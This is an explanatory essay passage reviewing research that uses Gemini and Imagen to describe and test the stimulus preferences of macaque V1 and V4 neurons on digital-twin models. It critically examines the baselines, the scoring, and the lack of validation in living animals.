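Neuroscientists have the same problem labelling neurons in the brain. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, most neurons are described well by a short formula for a striped patch with a certain angle and stripe width. No such formula exists for V4, a later area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) instead wrote text descriptions of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaque monkeys. They generated images from the descriptions and tested them on a digital twin, a network that predicts how strongly each recorded neuron would respond to an image. Tamar Rott Shaham, a member of the team, had earlier led the work on MAIA.

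### What the twin is and how well it predicts

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) describe the recordings and the twins in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. Two monkeys per area looked at a fixed point while photographs, mostly from ImageNet, appeared for 120 milliseconds each. Thin probes in the cortex recorded spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. A neuron's response to an image is the number of spikes it fires in about a tenth of a second, starting shortly after the image appears.

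Researchers can show only 7,500 to 15,000 different images in a recording session, too few to search thoroughly for what a selective neuron responds to most. The twin can estimate responses to millions. It consists of a core, taken from an ordinary image network, and a readout for each neuron. For V1, the researchers used an early stage of a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and adjusted it to fit the recordings. For V4, they used a middle layer of a ResNet50 and left it unchanged. Each readout learns which position in the image affects the neuron's response and how to weight the core's features there. A V4 neuron in the twin is therefore little more than a weighted sum of ResNet50 features.

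The researchers tested the twins on photographs left out of the training, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, which the monkeys had seen 20 to 50 times each. They kept a neuron if the twin's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. In V1, 443 of 453 neurons passed (98%), but in V4 only 205 of 394 did (52%). This threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in the average responses.

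A reviewer of the paper thought the V4 figure was low enough to cast doubt on the V4 results. Karantzas and colleagues attribute the low figure to the complexity of V4 neurons and to missing context, because the twin is given only a cropped image, without the images shown just before it. Lad and colleagues' percentages cover only the neurons that passed, so a 96% success rate in V4 means success for half of the V4 neurons recorded.

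### From photographs to two descriptions

For each neuron, the procedure has six steps:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, adjusted to equal contrast. The researchers keep the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles text and images, writes a caption for each photograph, detailed enough for someone to recreate the picture.
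3. Gemini reads the captions of the 15 highest photographs, without the pictures, and writes a paragraph on what they share. It covers shape, colour, size and position, and what can vary. A second paragraph does the same for the 15 lowest.
4. Gemini turns each paragraph into 15 varied prompts, and Google's text-to-image model Imagen 4.0 makes one image from each.
5. The researchers rotate each image through all angles, shift it slightly and resize it by up to 10%, and keep the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest for the suppressing images.
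6. The score is the percentile of that response among the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

Like Describe-and-Dissect, the method has a language model summarise captions, because these models compare many texts more reliably than many pictures. But the captions are far more detailed, and the instructions are to describe visual features instead of naming objects, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" for an eye. This should help with neurons that detect a pattern found in many objects. Gemini writes each description once and gets no feedback from the twin, so it can't adapt the descriptions to the test as LINE does. However, the researchers refined the instructions on a few V4 neurons, and they did not check how much the results depend on the wording.

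### The scores

Lad and colleagues used random photographs as the baseline, and rotated, shifted and resized them in the same way. The table gives the share of neurons that passed each threshold.

| Area | Images meant to | Threshold (percentile) | Neurons | Generated images | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | excite | above 95th | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | excite | above 99th | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
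| V4 | suppress | below 5th | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | suppress | below 1st | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | excite | above 95th | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | excite | above 99th | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | suppress | below 5th | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | suppress | below 1st | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The paper is unclear about whether it scores a neuron by the best of its 15 images or by their median. The caption of the results table refers to the best, while a figure shows the median. This matters because 15 photographs picked at random would include at least one above the 95th percentile for 54% of neurons, even without any rotation, so the baseline of about 8% can't come from the best of 15. The comparison would be unfair if the generated images were scored by their best and the photographs were not.

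The score is more likely the median in both columns. Only 59.5% of V1 neurons had suppressing images below the 10th percentile, while the best of 15 random photographs would fall below it for 79% of neurons. A median score would also make the result stronger, because at least half of a neuron's varied images must pass.

The thresholds are still low. About 64,000 of the photographs lie above the 95th percentile, whereas Gemini wrote the description from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their images may produce much weaker responses than those 15 do.

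Random photographs are also an easy baseline to beat. Karantzas and colleagues found that the photographs that most excite one neuron are more likely than random ones to strongly excite other neurons in the same area. Images generated from another neuron's description might therefore pass the test quite often. Swapping descriptions between neurons, as Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues did for a language model, would show how often.

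A different analysis gives some evidence that the descriptions are specific. For every pair of neurons, Lad and colleagues measured how similarly the twin's whole population responds to the two neurons' top photographs, then did the same with the images generated from the two descriptions. Across all pairs, the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. The correlation would be close to zero if the descriptions were interchangeable.

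### Why V1 is harder to describe

Images generated to excite a neuron worked equally well in both areas, unlike in artificial networks, where scores fall in the lower layers. But the V1 result is easier to achieve because the researchers rotate the images through every angle, and the angle of an edge is one of the main things a V1 neuron responds to. "A vertical edge" and "a horizontal edge" would get about the same score, so the test can't show whether the description has the angle right. Lad and colleagues defend the rotation by arguing that a text-to-image model can't match a neuron's preferred angle.

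They also count it as a success that the V1 descriptions mention edges, stripe width and contrast, as decades of research would predict, although the method has no neuroscience built into it. But Gemini's training data very likely included material about V1, so the descriptions are not fully independent of that research.

Much of the information missing from the V1 descriptions seems to be lost when Gemini condenses 15 captions into one paragraph. Lad and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between neurons' responses correlated with the similarities between the texts about them. In V1, the correlation was 0.51 for the captions and 0.23 for the finished descriptions. In V4, it was 0.36 for both.

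The suppressing descriptions fail most often in V1. Most of the neurons that fail the strictest threshold also fail the loosest. The strictest is passed by 47.8% of the neurons, and loosening it adds only another 12%. Lad and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative.

One is that many different things suppress a V1 neuron, and a single paragraph can't cover them. A description that named just one of them would pass, but Gemini might blend several into something that doesn't suppress the neuron. Against this, Karantzas and colleagues found that the photographs that activated a V1 neuron least resembled one another for 281 of 315 neurons, almost as many as for the photographs that activated it most (293).

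The other explanation is that language and text-to-image models are too imprecise about angles and stripe widths. That is plausible, but Lad and colleagues add that a wider range of images suppresses a neuron than excites it, so an imprecise image should still suppress the neuron but fail to excite it. Imprecision should therefore make the exciting descriptions fail more often, but the suppressing descriptions failed more often.

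Another 95 neurons in V1 and 39 in V4 have no suppressing description. These are sparse neurons, which respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Their baseline firing is so low that suppression barely shows, and the twin can't predict which images give their lowest responses.

### What the suppressing side adds

Many visual neurons fire steadily even when the animal sees a blank grey screen, and some images push them below that rate. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in a macaque's V4. The researchers used models of the neurons to choose photographs, then showed the monkey those photographs. Photographs chosen to excite a neuron typically produced a response at the 98.5th percentile of its responses to random photographs, and those chosen to suppress it produced one at the 5.5th percentile, below its response to the blank screen.

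A score based only on high activation misses this half of a neuron's behaviour. Suppose two neurons fire 20 spikes per second for most photographs and 60 for an eye. A fine grid lowers the first neuron's rate to 5 and leaves the second's at 20. Images generated from "eye" would get nearly the same AUC for both neurons, and only images of a grid would show the difference.

The lower half also helps predict responses to ordinary photographs. Gondur and colleagues found that a model trained on both the exciting and the suppressing images predicted a V4 neuron's other responses better than one trained on the exciting images alone. Karantzas and colleagues measured how closely photographs resemble a neuron's highest and lowest images. For non-sparse V4 neurons, these two similarities explained 23% of the variation in the twin's responses, compared with 4% for similarities to random images.

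Testing both exciting and suppressing images also controls for any general effect of using generated images, as MAIA's neutral images do. If Imagen's pictures raised every neuron's response whatever they showed, the exciting images would score too high and the suppressing images too low. In V4 both kinds pass, so such a shift can't explain the result.

The test would be less useful for many artificial neurons, which can't output less than zero. Gondur and colleagues compared the skewness of neurons' responses. Skewness is near 0 when some images strongly excite a neuron and others strongly suppress it, and high when there are only exciting images. The median was 0.87 for their V4 neurons and 4.43 for a late layer of ResNet50. The suppressing side also doesn't correct the exciting side's bias towards narrow descriptions.

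### No monkey saw the generated images

Lad and colleagues tested the generated images only on the twin. They also used the twin's predictions to select the photographs that Gemini described, so the score can't reveal the twin's mistakes. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to fur, the top photographs will show fur, Gemini will describe fur, and generated images of fur will score highly, even though the real neuron might not respond to them.

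How likely this is depends on how well such twins predict responses to unusual images. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar twin, based on the same layer of ResNet50, in a living monkey. For each of 55 neurons, they synthesised the image with the highest predicted response and showed it to the animal on the same day. This image excited the neuron more than images made for other neurons did, and more than the best of 5,000 natural photographs. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.61 for both ordinary photographs and the images in this test.

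This is good evidence that the twin's predictions hold beyond photographs. But Willeke and colleagues picked the six best-predicted neurons in each session and tested only images meant to excite them. Gondur and colleagues also tested suppression, using natural photographs and different models. Neither team showed the animals pictures from a text-to-image model.

For a rough calculation, suppose that predicted and recorded responses both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. An image at the 99th percentile in the twin would then have an expected response at about the 92nd percentile in the real neuron, and it would exceed that neuron's 95th percentile only 38% of the time. For a neuron at the cut-off correlation of 0.4, the figures are the 82nd percentile and 22%. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic because noise in the recordings lowers the measured correlation, but the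 share of real neurons that pass could still be well below 96%.

The models may also share biases, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge. ImageNet supplied the photographs for the search and the training data for the V4 twin's core, and it probably overlaps with the training data for Gemini and Imagen. Features common in ImageNet are then easy to caption, easy to draw and well represented in the twin. The V4 result could partly reflect Gemini's ability to describe combinations of ResNet50 features. Random photographs don't rule this out, because they come from ImageNet too.

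Running Lad and colleagues' generated images through a second V4 model would show how much the scores depend on ResNet50, without further animal experiments. Karantzas and colleagues have already trained such a model, with a different design and no ResNet50 core, and its predictions of which images most excite and suppress each neuron agreed with the first model's. Both models were trained on the same recordings, so this check could miss errors that come from the data, and only new recordings would reveal them.
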